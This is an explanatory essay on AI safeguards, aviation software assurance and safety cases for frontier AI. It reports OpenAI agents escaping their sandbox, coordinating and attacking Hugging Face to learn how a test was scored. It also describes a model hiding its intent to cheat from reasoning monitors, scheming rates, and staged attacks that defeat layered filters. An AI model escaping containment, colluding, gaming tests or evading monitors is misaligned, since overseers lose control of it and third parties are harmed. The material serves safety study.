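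METR investigated independently and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Early reports described the attack as an attempt to cheat, since Hugging Face held the answers to the test. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation was scored.

The shared service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began handling this as a security incident the next day. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not link its own agents to it until 20 July, a week after it ended. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the incident was like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers.

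OpenAI called the incident a warning shot. Help Net Security reported that, besides the pauses that followed, the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable. This was the right kind of repair because it addressed the overlap between the barriers. OpenAI also concluded that isolation alone can't contain a highly capable model, and it now monitors all internal use of frontier models with tools.

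### A hazard that searches

The one-in-a-million calculation assumed that dangerous cases arrive at random, as gusts of wind do. But an attacker looks for the weakest point, and an AI agent trying to finish a task may do the same.

Repetition alone raises the chance that an unlikely event will happen at least once, as with a hazard that recurs on every flight. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Spread over 1,200 agents, that is only about 830 attempts each.

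An attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt needs far fewer attempts to get past all of them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past any one layer, getting past three independent layers at once takes a million attempts on average. An attacker who can find a gap in one layer at a time, and reuse each gap once found, needs only about 300, because the attempts required for each layer are added rather than multiplied.

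McKenzie and colleagues (2025) showed in *STACK* that attackers can get through layered safeguards. One set of filters they built around a model blocked every harmful request in a test collection, even under several known attacks. When they attacked the layers in stages, 71% of the requests succeeded.

Developers can make it harder for an opponent to find a way through the layers by not revealing which layer blocked a request, limiting attempts and closing gaps quickly. Even with these measures, developers can't multiply the layers' miss rates together as if their failures were independent. A miss rate from a fixed set of tests measures performance only on those tests, and a capable opponent will look for attacks they don't cover. For a safeguard against misuse or escape, it is more useful to measure how much effort a determined team needs to defeat it and how likely the team is to be noticed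 while trying.

### Detection and time

Layered safeguards make an attacker easier to detect, because failed attempts to get past them can raise alarms. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, the chance that 300 attempts go unnoticed is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An attacker who has to get past three barriers therefore gives defenders many more chances to notice the attack than one who faces a single barrier, provided that the monitor doesn't have a blind spot covering every attempt.

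OpenAI has some evidence that monitoring can give early warning. It replayed recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, Business Today reports. That was more than 30 hours before the original breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI built the expanded system after the incident and ran the test itself, and agents in a recording can't change their behaviour to avoid a monitor.

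When isolation failed in the September escape, the monitoring layer still worked. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took much longer, though still well under July's 30 hours. OpenAI later added blocks in two independent layers of its isolation.

It is uncertain how long monitoring will keep working. Monitors rely partly on the reasoning that models write out. If a model writes that it intends to cheat, a reviewer can catch this before it cheats. A model that can do more without writing down its steps gives monitors less to read. OpenAI tests how easy its models are to monitor during training and again before release, and according to InfoCom, it finds that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

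Training can also weaken the monitoring of a model's written reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave the intention out and often went on cheating. The attempt to strengthen one safeguard, the model's trained behaviour, had weakened another, the monitor. Developers can avoid this problem by not penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning, but they then lose an easy way to correct bad behaviour.

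Because of this trend, critics don't want monitoring to replace fixing the model. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi responds to an earlier case in which OpenAI took an internal model offline and built new safeguards around it. He praises the company for its candour and accepts outside control as one layer. But he argues that if a model will work around its restrictions whenever it can, catching each attempt isn't a medium- or long-term solution, and patching incidents one at a time lets the underlying fault grow. His objection is hard to answer with better monitors alone, since the model may also get better at evading them.

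Outsiders may soon be able to check how well these layers work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and, if so, whether the existing safeguards would detect it. If the evaluators record which attempts got past several safeguards, as well as how many got past each one, they could produce the first real estimate of how much the safeguards' failures overlap.

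## Design assurance levels and the certification of learned software

Failure rates are hardest to estimate for software safeguards. Aircraft regulators, like the US military, therefore assess how rigorously the manufacturer developed and checked a program, and they require more rigor if its failure would do more harm. The design assurance level is the grade that sets how much checking is required.

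### From a failure's effect to a level

Engineers list an aircraft's functions, such as showing the pilots their airspeed, and work out what would happen if each one stopped or gave a wrong result. The worst effect determines the design assurance level. The level determines how many objectives a software developer must meet under DO-178C, the guidance that American and European regulators accept for airborne software.

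| Worst effect of the failure | Most often it may happen, per flight hour | Level | Objectives | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, usually with most people aboard | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Each condition in each decision |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Each decision, both ways |
| Major: injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Each statement |
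| Minor: slight inconvenience or extra work | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | None |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 | None |

An objective is a result that the developer must show, for example that the code complies with its detailed requirements. Someone other than the author has to check about 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A, but only a few at Level D.

Regulators derived the limit of one in a billion from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

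(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000.

An assurance level is only as reliable as the hazard assessment used to set it. Boeing classified an unwanted command from the 737 MAX's MCAS software as only Major in normal flight, because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The software did what its requirements specified, so stricter checking of the code against them would not have prevented the crashes.

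### Four tests for three lines

Tracing is central to DO-178C. Suppose an airliner's spoilers, panels that rise from the wing to reduce lift, must deploy on touchdown. Engineers turn this into a detailed requirement that the spoilers deploy if the pilot has armed them and the wheels are either carrying weight or spinning. A programmer then writes three lines of code to meet it.

```
deploy = False
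if armed and (weight_on_wheels or wheels_spinning):
    deploy = True
```

The developer traces the requirement down to these lines of code and to the tests that check it, which shows that nothing is missing. Tracing from the code back to the requirement shows that the program does only what was asked for.

Coverage measures how much of the code those tests run. A tester who sets all three inputs to true runs every line, which is enough for Level C. A second test, with all three false, makes the decision come out false and satisfies Level B. But if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", both tests would still pass, and the spoilers would stay shut when an aircraft landed on a wet runway and its wheels slid without spinning.

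Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself.

| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the arming, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 only in the spinning. Test 1 would expose the mistyped "and". A decision with 20 conditions would need at least 21 such tests, whereas trying every combination would take more than a million.

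### Full coverage of the wrong behaviour

A single artificial neuron can do the same job. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, this version gives the right answer in all eight cases:

```
total = 2*armed + 1*weight_on_wheels + 1*wheels_spinning
deploy = total > 2.5
```

The code now contains one decision with one condition. Two tests, one with every input at 1 (a total of 4) and one with every input at 0 (a total of 0), achieve the coverage that Level A requires. But if the threshold were 1.5, both tests would still pass with full coverage, and the spoilers would open in flight as soon as the pilot armed them.

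In conventional software, an engineer has to justify a constant such as 2.5 from a requirement. Training sets billions of such numbers in a large network, and no requirement explains any one of them. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) noted in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* how hard it is to relate a model's weights to a system's requirements.

Researchers have instead tried measuring coverage by counting how many of the network's neurons a set of tests activates. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that tests designed to raise this count could be worse at finding faults.

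### Three billion hours

If coverage is a poor guide to a network's behaviour, developers still cannot test that behaviour for long enough to show that catastrophic failures are sufficiently rare. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent hour of testing, the chance of *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about *e*^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* per hour.

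To show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, engineers would have to run the system for three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to fly that many hours. If the system failed and engineers changed the program, the count would in principle start again.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and rejected two ways around it. Developers can't extrapolate far enough from the rate at which they find and fix bugs. Developers also can't multiply the failure rates of separately written versions, because showing that the versions fail independently would take about as much testing as measuring reliability directly.

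In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if someone starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another 1,000 is only about even. To be confident that the program will run for a long time without failing, that person needs evidence besides the test.

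The same rule of thumb applies to AI evaluations, where 10,000 runs without a failure support an upper limit of only about 3 failures per 10,000 runs. If customers ran a million similar tasks a day, that limit would still allow up to 300 failures daily, even if the model detected none of the runs as tests.

Aviation manages software risk through rigorous development. DO-178C assigns no failure probability to a Level A program, and meeting all 71 objectives doesn't prove that the program fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators rely on the objectives to remove mistakes before flight, and on the design of the wider system to contain any that remain. The best evidence that this works is the record of airliners, which fly tens of millions of hours a year with very few accidents traced to coding errors. But people wrote that code to meet requirements, so the record is much weaker evidence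 about software that learns from data.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a substitute, called learning assurance, in a concept paper whose second edition appeared in March 2024. The developer still writes requirements for the learned component, but much of the evidence concerns the training data and how well the model performs on data it has not seen.

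The method depends on an operational design domain, a description of the conditions under which the component has to work. For a hypothetical network that finds runways in camera images, this might cover altitude, distance, approach angle, light and weather. Dividing each of these five into four ranges gives 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Engineers can then check that the training and test images include enough of each combination, and discover gaps before certification, such as having almost no images of wet runways at dusk. The same description also defines when the aircraft should stop relying on the network.

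Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that EASA sets objectives without prescribing the tools or methods to meet them. They supply some of the missing steps, but say that their framework isn't enough for a complete assurance case.

EASA also limits where developers can use the method. At first, it will not accept a learned component that contains Level A or B items, because there is no agreed way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives. Components trained by unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, can't go above Level D. Aviation rules sometimes let engineers develop an item to a lower level if an independent item backs it up, but EASA's paper doesn't allow this inside a learned component.

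SAE International, which writes engineering standards, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment, have been working since 2019 on an industry standard that will have similar limits. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only models trained on labelled data before they enter service and then frozen. A manufacturer can't use the standard if its hazard assessment requires an aircraft component to meet a level above C. For ground equipment used in air traffic control, the draft allows one level higher than EASA's paper initially would.

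Freezing the model keeps the evidence valid. The draft also treats safety in machine learning as meeting set performance thresholds with an accepted error rate. This gives engineers a testable requirement, but it also brings back the statistical limit, which may partly explain why the draft stops at Level C. Demonstrating the Major limit of 1 failure in 100,000 hours by testing alone would take 300,000 failure-free hours. That is still a lot, but simulation might supply some of them.

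### Where the rules stand

The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE is late. They aimed to publish it in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, but EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning, which frontier developers use heavily, is due in mid-2027.

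EASA's formal rules are at an earlier stage. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers assurance, human factors and ethics for AI that assists or works with people. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. The comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses to the comments. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

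In June, EASA (2026) released a third edition of the concept paper for comment, adding reinforcement learning and systems that act without a person present. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary, says the new edition would let an AI system drop one assurance level if it demonstrably made flying safer overall, but never where a failure could be catastrophic. That would soften the second edition's ban on reductions. In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

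The Federal Aviation Administration has published less detail. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The agency plans to start with lower-risk uses and gain experience before it considers more critical ones.

Regulators have approved very little learned software. EASA's 2023 AI roadmap explains that the agency has applied its guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one design. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager said that a system for spotting other aircraft might gain approval early in 2026, but no approval appears to have been announced. No regulator appears to have certified a learned component at Level A or B for a passenger aircraft.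 In February 2026, Werner and colleagues wrote that aviation did not yet have a certification process for AI-based systems.

Learned software has flown in more demanding roles, but only in experiments. In 2023, AI agents flew the American X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed fighter. Safety pilots were aboard and could take over at any time.

### A simple program to guard a complex one

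Engineers can also use run-time assurance to limit what a learned component can do, as in the satellite docking example. If a monitor detects that the aircraft is approaching a dangerous state, a simpler backup takes over. ASTM International, a standards body, has published a standard practice for aircraft that use this arrangement.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works similarly, but it guards against pilot error. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

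In a hypothetical system, a neural network issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses one such command in a million. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in a billion hours. Testing can establish the network's failure rate. The monitor has to meet the harder target, but it can be a short conventional program that engineers develop to Level A. It also has to act early enough for the aircraft to recover, for example by warning of a hill while there is still time to climb.

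The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X looks up its advice to pilots in precalculated tables, which take up too much memory for much of today's certified hardware. A neural network can compress the tables but introduces errors. Werner and colleagues describe a design called Safety Net that combines a network with conventional components so that the final advice stays correct. This works because engineers can compare the network with the right answer for every table entry, but no such table exists for a general-purpose chatbot.

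### Grading frontier AI

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, had something close to assurance levels for dangerous capabilities. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes its four levels of protection against misuse. Level 0 was safety training and filters, and Level 1 added the industry's other usual safeguards and regular attempts to defeat them. Level 2 required a structured safety argument that the number of incidents would stay below a set limit. Level 3 required the developer to prevent all access to the capability, which Google DeepMind called an open research problem.

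Like DO-178C, the levels demand more evidence as the potential harm grows. But McDermid and colleagues question the limit in Level 2, since even one incident would be too many if it involved a biological weapon. They suggest that the limit could apply to how often a safeguard had to intervene, rather than how often all safeguards failed. Frequent interventions would then give a warning before any harm occurred.

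*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes AI Assurance Levels numbered 1 to 4, which run from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the audited company. These levels describe how much confidence an audit provides, whereas a design assurance level sets how much work a developer must put into a component, based on the harm it could do. An AI rule could use both, but the shared word "assurance" makes them easy to confuse.

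A faithful copy of the aviation scheme would set a system's level by the worst effect of its failure. A model that could help someone start a pandemic and an agent that could disable a hospital would both belong at Level A. EASA does not yet accept learned components at that level, even for narrow tasks with labelled data. If frontier developers adopted aviation's levels unchanged, they could not certify their most capable models for unrestricted use.

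They would also need substitutes for three things that the levels depend on: requirements, bounded use and traceability.

Requirements are the easiest part to begin with. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, includes broad objectives such as benefiting humanity and rules such as protecting people's privacy. No test could establish that a model meets the broad objectives, but a developer could turn some of the rules into requirements like those in the joint aviation standard. For example, an agent might be required to exceed its permissions in no more than 1 in 10,000 tasks drawn from a specified set. To show that with 95% confidence, evaluators would need about 30,000 tasks with no violations.

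Bounded use is harder for frontier models because developers sell them for almost any purpose. O'Connor, a former flight test engineer, recommends borrowing the idea of a flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres that an aircraft can safely fly. Test pilots begin in the middle of the envelope, where engineers trust their predictions most, and work outward in small steps. An AI developer could give an agent access to one harmless system, study the agent's behaviour and add other systems gradually. O'Connor accepts that an AI model's envelope may have many more dimensions and may change as the model learns.

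The runway example had 1,024 combinations to cover, whereas a 50-word prompt drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, possible sequences. Most are nonsense, but nobody knows how to divide the rest into a manageable number of ranges. Attackers also look for inputs outside the tested range, while pilots try to stay within the aircraft's flight envelope.

McDermid and colleagues found a similar problem with a much simpler product. Car safety standards allow a supplier to assess a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the group advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle alone, or in some other arrangement. Analysing every possible use was harder than analysing one real car.

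Grading each use of a model would therefore make more sense than grading the model itself, as with the military's control categories. Sorting a shop's support requests might belong at Level D, and running commands on a hospital's network at Level A. Such grading would help businesses that build products on a model, but the developer would still have to address theft of the weights and malicious customers.

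Traceability has no good substitute yet. According to mefby's summary, EASA treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for it. Engineers can't say which requirement produced an output, but they can show that the data covered the conditions in which it was produced. This is weaker than tracing, and it isn't possible for a frontier model without a bounded use. A model's written reasoning can't replace traceability either, because it can leave out what most affected the output.

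The same summary says that EASA's latest draft allows some use of off-the-shelf large language models, with strict limits on how critical the task can be. It puts artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do almost anything, beyond "what can presently be certified".

Developers could apply aviation's methods more directly to the conventional software around a model. A program that checks which files an agent may open, or whether a job is still authorised to run, has requirements that engineers can trace and decisions that tests can cover. It can also serve as the monitor in run-time assurance, which is easier here than in aviation because most AI agents can stop, while an aeroplane has to keep flying. A developer could hold these checks to Level A standards today, but only for the dangers written into the requirements.

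## Safety cases

A developer writing a safety case chooses which checks to carry out, instead of following those set by an assurance level. The developer must then explain why the results show that the system is safe enough.

The safety case for the aircraft bracket has to explain why a bracket that held on a test rig will also hold in flight. The project's other documents don't explain this. A test report would record that a sample held 20 kilonewtons, a checklist that someone had carried out the test, and a certificate that the regulator had accepted the design. Readers of a safety case should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

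### The parts of a case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) sketches a safety case for a hypothetical chatbot. The table compares it with a safety case for the howitzer's loading arm and its light curtain.

| Part | Loading arm | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The arm is acceptably safe for its crew | The chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million per year |
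| Context | A trained crew, on a gun with a working curtain | Anyone with a free account can use it, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff |
| Argument | A death requires a soldier to reach in and the curtain to fail | The system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries |
| Evidence | The curtain stopped the arm in 49 of 50 tests | Capability tests, attempts by outsiders to misuse it, and experts' advice on where to set the limits |
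| Doubts | Mud could blind the curtain | Better prompts, tools or training could make it more capable after the tests |

The context limits what the case covers. Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case.

Safety engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim is broken into smaller claims until each one is supported by a piece of evidence, which helps a reviewer find unsupported claims.

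### From reactors to aircraft

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Industries such as energy and transport had mostly relied on design rules until then. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that rules didn't encourage companies to look for all the dangers in their own systems. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations in 1992.

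The UK Ministry of Defence also came to require safety cases for military aircraft, including old ones already in service. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but that critics think they create false assurance because an adequate case is very hard to write or review.

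### The Nimrod

A British accident supports the critics. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air and exploded before it could land, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct, which earlier modifications had left dangerously close to places where fuel could collect.

BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had compiled a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 to find hazards of this kind. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the deaths.

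Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people compiling the case therefore treated it as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence's project team didn't check the work properly, and neither did QinetiQ, which was supposed to advise the team independently.

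The Nimrod's safety case contained hazard lists, risk ratings and an independent adviser's approval, so anyone checking only that these parts were present would have passed it. An AI developer whose earlier models have caused no catastrophe may be tempted to assume that the next one is safe, as the people who prepared the Nimrod's case did about the aircraft.

### How AI researchers adopted the idea

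Joshua Clymer and colleagues brought safety cases to frontier AI in March 2024 with *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. They described four arguments that a developer could make:

- inability: the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried;
- control: it might be able to, but the measures around it would stop it;
- trustworthiness: it could cause a catastrophe but will reliably behave as intended;
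- deference: other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge it safe.

A developer would move down this list as its models improved, and each argument is harder to support than the one before.

In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues described how companies and regulators might use safety cases. A developer would write the case, a reviewer would look for faults in it, and a board or regulator would then decide. They also explained how a safety case differs from a frontier safety framework. A framework applies to all of a company's models and usually doesn't justify its thresholds, while a safety case covers one system and must also justify the thresholds.

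The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and its staff have helped write several partial examples. One is a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The developer breaks the claim into ways an attack could happen, chooses tasks to represent each, and tests the model on those tasks. Another example, written with the nonprofit Redwood Research, sketches a control argument for an AI agent that might try to steal data from the company using it. A red team, whose job is to attack the safeguards, makes the agent as good as it can at stealing data and measures how often the agent succeeds. The developer then has to argue that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use.

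Companies have adopted the idea of a safety case in different words. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* records that Anthropic's policy that year promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic replaced that version of the policy in February 2026. Its newer Risk Reports also present an argument about risk, but they weigh a model's risks against its benefits.

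### A model that can't do it

An inability argument can be short. Suppose that a developer wants to show that a new model meets Buhl and colleagues' limit of 1 in 10 million per year for biological attacks. (The test scores and other probabilities below are invented.) It argues as follows:

1. Novices can't make a pathogen that would kill 1,000 people unless someone helps them when their laboratory work goes wrong.
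2. A model that answers fewer than half of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly can't give them enough help.
3. This model answers 30% correctly.
4. The testers drew out the model's full ability, and nobody will improve it much before the next safety case.

The evidence for the third premise is very good. If the model answered 300 of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap of 20 points. The evidence for the fourth premise is weaker, partly because the model may have recognised the test.

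But the second premise carries most of the weight, and the test results don't support it at all. It connects a score to what a person could do in a laboratory, and the developer probably took it from a panel of experts. Suppose that the experts are 99% sure of it, and that if they are wrong, the model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year. The risk from that doubt alone is

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 per year,

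which is a hundred times the limit. To meet the limit, the experts would have to be at least 99.99% sure. A million more questions to the model wouldn't make them any surer. A trial in which novices attempted comparable but harmless laboratory work, with and without the model, would be relevant evidence, though no trial of a practical size could justify 99.99%.

A developer could respond by making a weaker claim, for example that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. That might be an honest case, but someone would then have to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

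Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. OpenAI can no longer make one for Astra in cybersecurity, because it has found that the model has the Critical capability. It has to argue instead that its safeguards work or that Astra won't misuse its capabilities.

### The objections from York

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, a centre of research on safety cases. They support using safety cases for frontier AI but think that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method. Clymer's group and Buhl's both justify safety cases for AI by citing their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That justification holds only if AI safety cases keep the techniques those industries use.

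Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. A safety engineer starts a case when design starts and maintains it until the system is retired, so the case influences what gets built. AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model. Clymer and colleagues, for example, limited theirs to a "deployment window" and focused on decisions to deploy. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests.

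A through-life case for AI would include earlier decisions, such as whether to filter information about weapons out of the pre-training data and whether to build a new architecture that might hide the model's reasoning from monitors. Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the case by stage, because a decision at one stage changes the risks at the next. Staff at the AI Security Institute had split it this way when they proposed a separate "pretraining safety case". The institute's staff also implied that a developer's organisation and training culture matter only in cases for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest that they matter more for powerful models, because people who can't see inside a model depend more on the organisation that runs it.

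They also found that the cyber template presents evidence without argument. It supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack with a test result, but doesn't explain why that result is sufficient. The second premise in the biological example has the same gap.

The third objection concerns hazard analysis, which in other industries comes before the safety argument. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But a model that has learned the wrong goal is hazardous whether it causes a wrong invoice or a disaster. Feakins and colleagues ask whether such a flaw becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. A narrow definition can also exclude useful warnings, because minor failures may have the same cause as a major one.

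Feakins and colleagues also make two smaller criticisms. They object that Clymer and colleagues suggested turning good safety arguments into fixed standards, when safety cases became popular as an alternative to such standards. They also point out that none of the AI work they surveyed had been formally peer reviewed.

### Their own attempt

Feakins and colleagues include a case study in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) whose main claim is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. Under that claim, the case study addresses two hazardous events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

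For weapons, the analysis starts with the cause of the risk, which is that a model learns about pathogens from training data too vast to clean completely. Developers can use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, they can add deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The person responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

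For deceptive alignment, the paper cites research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the same training cut a model's rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk.

The case study answers the objection about timing by showing which control acts at which stage. It is much weaker as an argument that a system is safe, because its evidence comes from published research rather than results from a particular model, and it does not state how much risk remains. At a scheming rate of 1%, a model that did 10,000 such tasks a day would cause up to 100 incidents a day, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the model could do in a single incident. For weapons, the paper's example of an accepted risk is that training on human feedback may make the model more sycophantic. This is a side effect of the safeguard, but the hard decision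 is whether to accept the remaining chance that somebody gets useful help with a weapon.

AI researchers can also reply that their proposals focused less narrowly on deployment than Feakins and colleagues suggest. Clymer and colleagues said that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. Buhl and colleagues used deployment as their main example but noted that in some fields a safety case begins before development and continues throughout the system's life.

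A better reply is that AI developers can't predict the effects of their design decisions as well as aircraft makers can. An engineer can calculate how much a thicker spar will strengthen a wing, but a developer who changes a training dataset often has to test the model to learn the effect. An AI safety case would therefore rely more on late testing than an aircraft case does, even if the developer did everything that Feakins and colleagues recommend. The AI case should still cover early decisions, some of which, such as removing weapons data, have fairly predictable effects.

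### What is the system, and how good must it be?

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on the assurance of critical computer systems for decades, ask more basic questions in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025): what the system is, how good it has to be, how its criticality should affect its development, and how much to trust it.

One concern is that AI developers define the system's boundary too narrowly. A safety case for a model might cover its weights and filters but not the network it runs on, the staff who respond to alerts or the customers who connect it to other software. In July's Hugging Face breach, part of the failure was in a shared internal service, which a safety case for the model alone would not have covered.

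Bloomfield and Rushby also think that AI safety frameworks include too little about which risks are tolerable. A critical system needs to be orders of magnitude more reliable than an everyday one, and simply scaling up the methods used for everyday systems isn't enough to demonstrate that reliability.

British regulation partly defines how good a system must be. Whoever is responsible for a risk must reduce it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", the point at which the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest this principle for AI because ordinary risk assessment does not work when the worst outcome is human extinction. If the severity is effectively infinite, even a tiny probability produces an infinite risk.

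Reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable" means adding safety measures until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. When everyone could die, almost no measure is grossly disproportionate, so a developer could never show that it had done enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also sets a ceiling, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public, above which a risk is normally unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. An AI safety case would need a ceiling too, and it would have to count how many people could die together, because the same risk per person could mean separate deaths or everyone dying at once.

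### Arguing for a conclusion

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that companies should focus on publishing risk reports rather than safety cases, because asking for safety cases could make a company's reasoning worse. Staff who have to show that a model is safe will look for reasons to believe it and may leave out findings that don't fit. In a risk report, they have to say how dangerous the model is, so they can conclude that it is quite dangerous.

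The Nimrod's safety case is an example of what Greenblatt fears. Haddon-Cave proposed a similar remedy to his, which was to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would concentrate on danger. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea. They regard Greenblatt's complaint as one safety engineers have long made about bad safety cases, which they call "paper safety". In their view, a good case collects evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants.

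That reply describes safety cases done well, while Greenblatt is worried about what companies in a hurry will do. But risk reports don't remove the incentive either, because the company that writes one still wants to release its model. And an honest report that puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 doesn't stop a release unless someone has already decided that 1 in 1,000 is too much, whereas a developer that can't complete a safety case isn't supposed to proceed. A company could get some of the benefits of both by publishing its risk estimate and having someone who didn't write it decide whether it meets a limit.

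### OpenAI's guidelines for training

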